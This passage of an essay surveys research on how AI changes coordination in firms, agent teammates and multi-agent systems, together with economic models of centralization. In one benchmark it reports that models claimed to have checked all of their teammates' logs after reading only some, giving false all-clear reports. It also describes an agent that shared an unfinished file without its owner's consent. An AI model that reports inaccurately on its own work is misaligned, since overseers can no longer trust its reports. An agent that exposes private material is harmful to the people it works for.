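Customer support falls between coordination and capability. Novices no longer needed to ask experienced colleagues for help, because AI spread those colleagues' knowledge across the company. This counts as coordination if the term includes putting dispersed knowledge to use. If it covers only the time and effort of working together, the study provides little evidence about coordination.

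The replacement may also be temporary. When the company changes its product, somebody has to work out the new answers before a model can learn them from the record. The best support workers are the most likely to do this, yet they gained almost nothing from the tool. A company that relies on such a system may therefore need to pay them for teaching it as well as for serving customers.

### An AI teammate on more than 20 teams

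Unlike an assistant, an AI agent can start a conversation, file a report or arrange a meeting without being asked. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied one such agent, Team Agent, which Google developers had built to reduce coordination work. It joined the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company and sent more than 11,000 responses over five months. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, choosing people with both good and bad opinions of it.

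Team Agent did sometimes pass knowledge between people. One engineer had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. When a team leader asked Team Agent for a good design document a month later, it found this one, and the leader approved it. It also summarized discussions that people had missed and persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread.

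But it also created work. It treated old drafts as current and left so many comments about contradictions between versions that developers lost part of a morning reading them. It tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports, apparently without taking into account that executives don't fix bugs. It offered to book a meeting for two people who were enjoying an argument, and they had to decline. It also shared a link to an unfinished poster because the file was in the team's folder, although the owner didn't want anyone to see it yet.

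These mistakes involve tacit knowledge that no single document contains, such as which draft is out of date or when a disagreement is friendly. People also disagreed about what Team Agent should do. Some liked its jokes and reminders, while others disliked being managed by software. One user compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people, and Mollick's team found much the same with theirs.

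Team Agent's presence could also make people coordinate less with each other. When it reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem, and the person who had asked got no help. Some users felt watched and moved sensitive conversations to private chats. One user suspected the whole team was using its chat less. To protect privacy, the developers kept private conversations with Team Agent out of its group work, so it could not quietly use what one person had told it, as a good project manager would.

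The interviews show what can go wrong and why, but not how often, or whether the teams got more done. The developers also designed Team Agent to be unusually forward, so a more reserved agent might cause fewer problems but also find fewer lost documents.

### Testing teamwork separately from capability

Some of these failures could have occurred because the model wasn't capable enough. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, developed mainly at Stanford, meant to rule this out. Its 240 tasks draw on sources such as aviation accidents, medical cases and coding problems. Each model first attempts the tasks alone with all the facts. Its teamwork is scored only on the tasks it solves this way, so a low score should not mean that the tasks themselves were too hard.

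The model then joins a team of two to five members. In one version everyone behaves well, and in the other a teammate follows a script that causes trouble, for example by holding back a fact without realizing its importance. The teammates are also AI models, so the benchmark measures how agents respond to AI colleagues' behavior, not how well they get along with people.

Wu and colleagues tested 19 models, including the leading ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. Scores fell 20 to 47 points when a teammate caused trouble. The best model at its standard setting, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 76.6 out of 100. The leading models almost always refused unsafe shortcuts and obtained the facts they needed in 88 percent of tests, but passed only 45 percent of tests in which an upset colleague had withdrawn.

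They did worst in negotiations, fully passing only 14 percent of tests. They usually gave in to a colleague who threatened to walk away, but the resulting deals were still worth 95 percent of the best possible total for both sides.

Agents often failed to help because they never noticed that anyone needed it. In one task, a supplier announced that prices would rise by 9 percent on Monday, the day an absent colleague planned to place an £18,640 order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the same notice four times but protected only its own orders. In a hospital task, however, Claude noticed a colleague's scheduling mistake that GPT-6 Astra missed.

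*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organization, found similar lapses. Agents failed 274 checks because they relied on records or assumptions instead of asking the person who knew the answer, and 573 because they waited past a known deadline.

More capable models are generally better teammates on the Stanford benchmark, but models with nearly the same general capability differ by up to 11 points. Capability therefore seems to provide much of the skill needed for teamwork, but not all of it. Capability and coordination are hard to separate over time because a new model is likely to improve on both.

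An additional experiment that varied team size revealed a difference between models that the main tests did not. A model had to check its teammates' test logs, one of which concealed a forbidden change. With one or four teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear. With eight, they checked only some of the logs but made claims about all of them, and missed the change, in 21 percent of runs. With sixteen, they did so in 74 percent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol read all sixteen logs every time.

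## Will cheaper coordination favour markets or central control?

Most of the experiments so far treated the employer as fixed. If AI makes coordination cheaper, companies may also change what they do themselves, what they buy from others and who makes the decisions. Several theories published since 2025 start from this premise but predict opposite results, both of which Coase's theory allows. Some predict larger firms that head offices run in more detail, while others predict that small firms and their AI agents will do more of the work through markets.

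### Moving local knowledge to head office

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning. AI can turn local knowledge into data that head office can copy, and it can process far more of this data than any person could. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now work this out from its sales records.

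Their model is about who should own the assets of a business, such as a café chain with a head office and two local managers. All three can put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what a neighborhood likes to eat, and they bargain over the profit afterward. People who could earn more without the others get a larger share, so they have more reason to make the effort. A manager who owns a café could keep running it if the bargaining broke down, but a manager whose café belongs to head office would be left with nothing.

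Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the profit by the Shapley value, which pays each person the average of what they would add if the three joined the business in every possible order. The managers can work together only through head office. Let $v$ be what a little more effort from a manager adds when that manager works with head office and one café. If head office directs both cafés together, the same effort adds $\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is at least 1. A manager who owns a café and works alone gets $\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for the extra effort is

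$$\frac{\lambda v}{6}\ \text{ if head office owns the cafés,}\qquad \frac{v}{6}+\frac{\alpha v}{2}\ \text{ if the managers own them.}$$

The manager joins second, right after head office, in one sixth of the orders, and joins before head office in half of them. The first reward is larger when

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Owning the cafés never reduces head office's incentive to make an effort, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the condition requires that directing the cafés together make a manager's effort more than 60 percent more valuable.

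Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where only a café's own manager can know its neighborhood. Head office can own the second café but can't run it without that manager, so owning both brings no multiplier. The manager's reward under central ownership falls to $v/6$, and local ownership is better whenever a manager could earn anything alone. Once AI has recorded the managers' knowledge, head office can own that too, and the condition above applies again.

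Recorded knowledge is of little use if nobody at head office has time to use it. In a second version, there are $N$ similar managers and head office can process information about only $K$ of their cafés. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

For a chain of 100 cafés with $\alpha = 0.2$, the multiplier has to exceed these values:

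| Cafés that head office can process | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Imas and colleagues also expect larger firms, but their reason is that firms staffed by AI agents might grow from within.

Their evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

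These cases show that computers can help to centralize decisions, but they predate generative AI, and much else changed in retailing over those decades. In the 2006 survey of manufacturing firms, some business software was associated with more autonomy for plant managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that decentralization can become practical where it wasn't before if AI lets branches use what head office knows. They still expect central control to win where branches depend heavily on each other.

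### Agents that search, bargain and write contracts

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, look instead at buying from outside the firm, and expect AI agents to greatly reduce transaction costs. The scheduling company's agent could ask fifty security auditors for quotes at once, and 49 failed negotiations would cost the company almost nothing. An agent can also start early and keep negotiating, for example from January 2026 for a house to rent in the summer of 2027.

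Agents could also make better kinds of market practical. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way of matching two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. But the method requires people to rank their options, which is too much work when there are thousands of jobs. An agent could rank them using a paragraph about what someone wants.

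Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't predict outright that firms will shrink. Cheaper transactions favor markets only if their cost falls faster than the cost of organizing work inside firms.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, starting with congestion. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 5 of 100 jobs, so that the average employer receives 50 applications. If agents let everyone apply for 50 jobs, the average employer receives 500 applications for the same number of jobs. No applicant gains by being the only one to hold back. They expect platforms to respond by charging fees or checking identities, which would bring back some of the expense and effort that agents had removed. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets websites charge AI systems for collecting their pages.

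Prices may also stay hard to compare. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers of the same product charge the same price, but this largely did not happen. Sellers facing well-informed agents have more reason to obscure their prices. They may also customize their products so that no two offers are quite alike, or charge each customer a different price based on what their agent reveals.

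Much also depends on who supplies the agent. Customers might bring their own or use the platform's, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to borrowing shoes at a bowling alley. A platform's agent may steer customers toward whatever earns the platform most. Lower transaction costs could therefore produce many small sellers who all depend on a few very large intermediaries.

### How many people one manager can supervise

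*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* deals with spans of control inside a firm, so it does not predict whether firms or markets will grow. But it does help to show how far central control could go. Each worker takes up a fraction $c$ of a manager's time. With $K_A$ units of AI devoted to coordination,

$$c = f + \frac{c_0 - f}{1+\gamma K_A}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{c}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the fraction of time before AI, $\gamma$ is how effectively AI reduces it, and $S$ is the largest team the manager can handle. The floor $f$ is time that AI cannot save, because the manager has to make consequential decisions that nobody can easily test first. A newspaper editor, for example, can leave routine briefs to AI but still has to decide whether to run a contested story.

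Spans grow without limit if the floor is zero, but otherwise they never exceed $1/f$. The table compares no floor with a floor of 0.06 in a firm with 10,000 workers, using $c_0 = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1$ from the paper's illustration.

| Units of AI | Span, no floor | Layers of managers, no floor | Span, floor of 0.06 | Layers of managers, floor of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 8 | 3.3 | 8 |
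| 10 | 37 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 | 337 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The floor also determines managers' pay in the long run. If no manager has a floor and some gain more from AI than others, the pay gap between them keeps growing. If all have the same positive floor, they eventually reach the same span and earn the same. If their floors differ, the ratio of their pay depends only on the floors and the share of output that goes to workers. With a workers' share of 0.65, a manager whose floor is half a colleague's eventually earns about 57 percent more.

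The paper describes four possible paths, which depend on whether AI helps skilled managers most and whether it creates many new tasks. In one, "Rising Tide", savings are widespread and new tasks are plentiful. The February 2026 version said that a floor would leave these outcomes much the same. The September version corrects this and adds that new tasks may go undone if managers with positive floors have no time to supervise them.

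In the café model, a positive floor would also cap the number of cafés the head office can handle. To control more, it would have to hire more managers or let AI make some of the consequential decisions. Nobody has measured the floor in real firms.

### Small firms joined by a shared protocol

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect many firms to break up into specialists connected by AI agents. They compare the resulting structure to an hourglass. Users state what they want at the top, and competing specialist agents do the work at the bottom. The narrow middle is a protocol, a shared set of rules for sending requests and returning results. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

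Fifty suppliers might need up to 1,225 separate connections without a shared protocol, by the formula that Brooks used for programmers. A shared protocol reduces this to 50, because each supplier connects only once. A testable prediction is that adding another supplier should cost about the same however many there already are.

Connecting suppliers is useful only if someone can check their work. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves $k$ suppliers as

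$$b\,k^{g} + d\,q\,k^{2}.$$

The first term is the cost of testing each supplier's work separately, which rises slowly if the same tests can be reused, so that $g$ is less than 1. The second is the cost of making sure that different suppliers' work is consistent, and $q$ measures how much of the work has to be consistent. If $b = d = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, checking the work of ten suppliers costs about 3 if they are independent ($q = 0$), 13 if $q = 0.1$, and 53 if $q = 0.5$.

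The hourglass therefore suits work such as research and drafting, where people can review each piece separately. It is a poor fit for a bank's central ledger and probably for a hospital rota, where changing one nurse's shift affects everyone else's. Klein and Wieczorek assume that $g$ is less than 1 instead of deriving it, and so far they have only anecdotal evidence.

Klein and Wieczorek expect AI's effect on firm size to depend on how fast knowledge changes. In law, medicine and software, where it changes quickly, they expect large firms to lose business to specialists, who can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. In logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge is more stable, they expect AI to make large firms larger. But a chain with hundreds of branches can also spread the cost of keeping up, so specialists have an advantage only if they adapt faster than a large firm's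 own departments. Klein and Wieczorek think they will, because specialists don't have to coordinate updates with the rest of a company.

They also describe ways control could return to the center. The protocol's owner might start deciding which suppliers get work and on what terms. Customers might also prefer to deal with one large firm that accepts liability when an agent makes a costly mistake.

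In *Reshuffle* (2025), Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about digital platforms, argues that AI can coordinate parties who share no standards, because it can interpret each party's documents and data as they are. Shipping containers, by contrast, made world trade cheaper only after ports, railways and shipping lines agreed on standard sizes. If Choudary is right, the gains could come sooner than in Klein and Wieczorek's account, and could reach industries, such as construction, whose firms have never agreed on a common system.

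But translating between two firms' records doesn't settle their conflicts of interest. An AI system might work out that a builder's "completion date" matches a supplier's "final delivery", but the two firms could still disagree about who pays for a delay. Whoever runs the translation system would also see every firm's data. The firms might remain legally independent while one intermediary made many of the decisions, which would be neither a market of equals nor a single large firm.

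### Bargains that fail even when talking is free

People can fail to agree even when negotiating takes little time or money. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some worthwhile trades must fail when the buyer and seller keep their valuations private. The result holds if their possible valuations overlap, both are free to walk away, and no outsider subsidizes the deal. To make both sides honest, the rules would have to give each of them the whole gain from the trade, which adds up to twice what the trade produces.

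Suppose that an audit's value to the scheduling company and its cost to the auditor are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000. The audit is worth doing in half of all cases. Under the best possible rules, the two sides agree only if it is worth at least $25,000 more than it costs, which happens in 28 percent of cases. About 16 percent of the possible gains are lost. Faster agents cannot recover them, because the gains are lost when each side has a reason to bluff, however quickly they negotiate.

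One reply is that AI agents can bring more buyers and sellers into the market. Bluffing is riskier when a rival can take the deal, and the loss from bluffing shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows. This works for standard audits, but less well for unusual jobs that only one supplier can do.

AI could also estimate the other side's valuation from data, but Shahidi and colleagues expect customers' agents to withhold information to get better prices.

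Private information also gives people a reason to form firms. The theorem applies to people who can walk away after they learn what a job is worth to them. If they commit to rules beforehand, as employees partly do when they sign a contract, the right rules can in theory get all the worthwhile work done. So even if AI makes bargaining free, markets with many traders should gain more than markets with few, and some unusual work should stay inside firms.

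### Knowledge that nobody records

Central control also depends on being able to record what people know. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses*, which draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, argues that much competence is tacit, so an AI that replaces a single worker will face the same problem as a central planner. The essay acknowledges that developers now train models on human work in realistic settings, which gives the models some of the missing context.

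Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people may keep an advantage in reading faces and voices, and in rare situations with little data. But they argue that AI will collect more data on such situations and learn from fewer examples, so these exceptions should cover less and less of the economy.

Their reply is about what AI will be able to learn, but somebody also has to supply the data. The nurse's feel for a bad rota isn't recorded anywhere, and the nurse may have good reason not to help record it. In the café model, if head office owns both the café and the manager's knowledge, the manager has no fallback in a dispute. Managers who understood this would want to be paid before sharing their knowledge, or would keep it to themselves.

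### Knowledge that nobody produces

Even if AI could record everything people know now, someone would have to keep that knowledge up to date. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens if people rely on AI and stop learning. Good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. They benefit from what they learn about their own case, but their small contribution to general knowledge mostly benefits others, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to put into learning.

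In the simplest version, a person who makes effort $e$ gets

$$G(X)\,G(Y) - \frac{e^{a}}{a}, \qquad Y = Y_0 + m\,e + \tau.$$

$X$ is how precisely the community knows the general facts, and $Y$ is how precisely the person knows the specific ones. $G$ turns precision into the chance of being right. $Y_0$ is what the person knows at the start, $m$ is the amount that effort adds, and $\tau$ is the accuracy of AI advice about the person's own case. The last term of the payoff is the burden of effort, with $a$ greater than 1. More general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, but better AI advice makes it less so, because another clue adds little for someone who already has a good answer.

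General knowledge also goes out of date. If everyone's efforts together contribute $E$, next period's stock is given by

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X+E} + s,$$

where $s$ measures how fast the world changes. When $X$ is small, people have to replace about $sX^2$ each period to keep it from shrinking.

Whether a small stock of knowledge recovers or keeps shrinking depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The elasticity, $1/(a-1)$, is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by one percent. When the stock, $X$, is small, the reward is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, and the stock recovers only if the elasticity is below 4. Halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, effort only halves, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

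Above that line, AI advice that passes a certain level of accuracy eventually destroys all general knowledge, however much the community knows at the start. With less accurate AI, the outcome depends on that initial knowledge. Below the line, general knowledge doesn't collapse in this way, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases, AI can make people better off at first, but beyond some level of accuracy it makes them worse off.

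An elasticity of 4 is very high. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are well below 1, though effort spent on learning may respond more. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity, but they point to a decline in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, since people began asking AI instead. That fits the model, but fewer questions could also mean that AI is answering questions people had already solved. A decline in general knowledge is therefore much more plausible than a complete collapse.

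One remedy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is better pooling of what people learn, which raises the reward for effort and makes collapse less likely. AI might also produce general knowledge itself, as it has begun to do in mathematics. In that case, some general knowledge survives in the model even if people stop learning, but the main results still hold unless AI can fully replace human effort.

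Large firms have an advantage that the model leaves out. If one café manager discovers something useful to all 100 branches of a chain, the chain gains 100 times as much as an independent owner would and can afford to pay for the discovery. But central ownership takes away the fallback that gave managers a reason to learn, so the chain would have to reward them in some other way.

### How to tell the predictions apart

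The size of an industry's largest firms is a poor test of the two theories. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow mainly in sales, not employees. A firm with high sales and a small staff might control everything from head office or buy almost everything from independent suppliers. The two theories differ more clearly on other measures.

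| Measure | If central control gains | If markets gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a firm's costs paid to outside suppliers | Falls | Rises |
| Ownership of local branches | More belong to chains | More belong to the people who run them |
| Local managers' say over stock, hiring and prices | Falls | Stays the same or rises |

If Klein and Wieczorek are right, markets should gain in law and software while central control gains in logistics. The cost of coordination per task should also stay roughly steady as suppliers join a network. If it rises, their hourglass is not working. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* could be tested by recording how much time managers spend on major decisions for each person they supervise. If that time stops falling once AI has taken over the routine work, there is a limit to how far AI can reduce it.

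Greater capability could produce some of the same changes as cheaper coordination, because a firm whose programmers can check legal rules with AI buys less from outside lawyers. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would mix the effects of capability and coordination.

A chain could separate the effects of coordination from those of capability by giving all its branches the same AI model for everyday work. It would then randomly give some branches an agent that finds and hires outside suppliers, and others a system that sends their data to head office and returns instructions. Since every branch would have equally capable AI, differences in profit between the two groups would show which kind of coordination was worth more to that chain.

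## How well groups of AI agents work together

Patel's firm of copies and Klein and Wieczorek's network of specialists both depend on AI agents that can work together. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving the same problems to one agent and to a group. Groups did much better on some kinds of work and much worse on others, although most of these tests used models weaker than those of late 2026.

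### Dividing a task and combining the results

A multi-agent system has to split a task, let its members share what they find, and merge their results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this. In an independent team, the agents don't communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator agent gives each of the others part of the task, checks what they send back and writes the final answer. In a decentralized team, the agents read each other's work and debate for several rounds to reach agreement. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets its members message each other.

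To assess a merger, an orchestrator might have one agent read the news and regulators' statements, a second search company filings, and a third judge the effect on operations. It would then combine their reports.

A single agent would keep all this material in one *context*, the text a model can take into account at once. Agents in a team have separate contexts, so they have to compress what they know into messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting overhead a "coordination tax".

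### Why copies might coordinate better than people

People lose a lot of information when they pass it on. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, ran online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. They earned more if their message changed listeners' beliefs the way the original did. Others heard either the original or one of these messages.

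The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and how reliable it sounded. When listeners heard the forecast secondhand, their beliefs about what it predicted were 34 percent less sensitive to the original, and their beliefs about its reliability were 91 percent less sensitive. The people recording the messages remembered how reliable the forecast was when asked, and thought its reliability as important as the forecast itself, but it didn't come to mind while they were speaking. An on-screen reminder to mention both removed the difference. If every handoff lost as much, two handoffs would preserve about 40 percent of the information about the forecast but only about 1 percent of the information about its reliability.

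Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one AI model could avoid this loss by handing over their complete working state. The copies also have no careers to protect, and they share the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), so they represent information in the same way.

A complete handover takes up space in the receiving agent's context, and a hundred agents cannot each read everything the other 99 have written. Agents therefore often exchange short messages, which can leave out the same things that people's messages do. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents asked to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

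A common goal does not guarantee a division of labor either. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents trained together easily end up working separately.

Because copies tend to make the same mistakes, they also gain less from voting. Suppose three agents each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the team gets 78 percent right. If they always make the same mistakes, the team still gets only 70 percent right and costs three times as much to run as one agent.

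Discussion can make this worse when agents defer to each other. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that a simulated consensus among other agents leads a model to reason less independently and agree with them. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, criticism from the other agents eliminated a correct minority view.

### Why agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the reasons that groups of AI agents fail. In an early version of the study, expert annotators examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the dataset later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Imas and colleagues cite the study for failure rates of 41 to 87 percent.

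The study sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share from a version of the study with about 200 records. Poor specification, such as ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles, made up 42 percent of failures, misalignment between agents 37 percent, and poor checking of results 21 percent.

Imas and colleagues attribute the failure rates to misalignment between agents, lost context and broken checking. But the largest group of failures concerns how people set up the system, and a single agent can also misread an ambiguous instruction or fail to check its work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts misalignment between agents at 32 percent of failures. The largest part of this, 13 percent of all failures, is agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning, a problem that a single agent could also have. Failing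 to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 10 percent.

The failure rates also don't show whether a single agent would have done better. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organization. They tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but these were not enough either.

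### When a team beats one agent

Kim and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents that had the same tools and the same total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the percentage by which two kinds of team raised or lowered it.

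| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Commands in a computer terminal | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

Decentralized teams did best on web research, where they raised success by 9 percent, and on office tasks, by 6 percent. Across all tasks and team structures, the average change in success was −0.3 percent.

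Like the merger, the financial tasks divide into parts that agents can work on at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a task that one agent could do alone.

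The fixed budget made the test demanding because larger teams had to divide the tokens for each attempt, about 4,800 on average, among more members (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). This is a fair way to decide whether to split a given budget, but a company that adds a worker also gets that worker's hours. The scaling exponent also assumes that each added member brings extra working time, so these results can't be used to estimate it.

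Kim and colleagues also conclude that using a team tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and terminal work. But with only six kinds of task, it is hard to separate the effect of a high success rate from the effect of the task's structure. The statistical term for the success-rate effect also did not pass their strictest checks. If the rule is right, a more capable model will gain less from teamwork on any given task, but it could also attempt harder tasks, where its success rate would be low again and a team might help.

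In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. Imas and colleagues cite the larger number as evidence of poor coordination. That figure is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and it could not have risen 17-fold because single agents already failed about half the time.

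Checking seems to help. Agents working alone left out facts they had already established in 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent in teams with an orchestrator.

### Thirty copies that count as two

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent answers a team of copies provides. The title refers to Max Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull in a group. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not measure effort, but how much the agents' answers overlap. If any two agents' answers have a correlation of $\rho$, a team of $N$ is worth

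$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,\rho}$$

independent agents. With $\rho = 0$, thirty agents are worth thirty. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth 1.9, and no team of any size can be worth more than $1/\rho = 2$.

The correlation might fall as a team grows, so they set $\rho = cN^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the team size. If $\beta$ is 0, the number of independent answers can't exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, that number keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

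One study tested teams of up to 30 copies of a model, mostly the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy first answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after reading everyone else's. Thirty debating copies were worth about 1.2 independent agents on difficult multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on mathematical word problems.

On the multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before any discussion, with a correlation of 0.97. On the word problems, conformity raised the correlation from 0.51 before debate to 0.78 after it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each answer an agent reads from another agent has some chance of making it switch to the most common answer. Reading two answers in each of three rounds should therefore have about the same effect as reading six in one round, and their measurements roughly confirmed this.

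In one control group, agents saw only their own earlier answer before revising, and in the other they saw answers to unrelated questions. On the word problems, thirty agents in either group were worth about six independent ones, so reading each other's answers removed most of the variety. Debate's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of self-correction's, and self-correction alone raised accuracy by as much as 18 points. Much of the benefit people credit to debate may therefore come from agents reconsidering their answers.

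These tests are weak evidence of how well agents divide work, because every agent answered the same question and four-choice questions leave little room for different answers. Agreement is not a problem when the answer is right, but the copies also made many of the same mistakes. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models might be harder to sway.

### How much work a hundred agents do

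Imas and colleagues also cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that a group's output is proportional to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. This power is the scaling exponent $\gamma$ in the formula $Y = A\,n^{\gamma}$. The table shows the implied output relative to that of one agent.

| Agents | Output if the exponent is 0.48 | Output if the exponent is 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
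| 100 | 9.1 | 22.9 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 110 |

A hundred agents working together produce about 9 to 23 times as much as one agent, and doubling a team's size raises its output by only 39 to 60 percent. In the model by Imas and colleagues, bigger AI firms would always be more productive if the exponent relating output to team size were above 1, but both estimates of it are well below that.

As Imas and colleagues point out, this probably understates the value of AI teams because it leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner. If the scheduling company runs 100 agents for a day, it pays for 100 agent-days and gets the work one agent would do in 9 to 23 days. One agent is much cheaper if the company can wait. But if the hospitals' rotas have stopped working, a repair today could easily be worth several times the price of one in two weeks.

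Ringelmann's results show that people can lose about as much by working in groups. In a group of eight, each person pulled roughly half as hard as someone pulling alone, so the eight did the work of about four. This is an exponent of two thirds, near the top of Ord's range. But people pulling a rope have nothing to specialize in. Becker and Murphy expected large teams to be worthwhile because their members learn different things, and identical copies of an AI don't do that unless somebody gives them different information or training.

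A single range also hides the differences between tasks that Kim and colleagues found, and it may not apply to newer models. Wu and colleagues found that two Claude models became less reliable in larger teams but GPT-6 Astra did not, so some of the losses seem to depend on the model. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) classifies communication problems but examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often teams fail.

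Imas and colleagues propose testing this more directly by giving each copy the same amount of computing, adding more copies, and recording how total output grows. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether coordination is improving. For now, Noam Brown of OpenAI credits coordination between agents with less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs.

### Would different agents do better?

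If copies fail because they think alike, a mixed team might do better. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major discoveries will come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than one superintelligent agent. A diverse group searches more widely and is slower to settle on a wrong answer. Some members can also stick closely to the evidence while others pursue unlikely ideas, and it is hard for one researcher to do both.

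Singer and Garzino Demo take their examples from the history of science. In the mid-twentieth century, an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers blamed acid. A few kept working on the bacterial theory, which proved correct in the 1980s. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones. The proof assumes that wherever one member gets stuck short of the best solution, another can make progress. The dispute is over whether this assumption holds for AI models.

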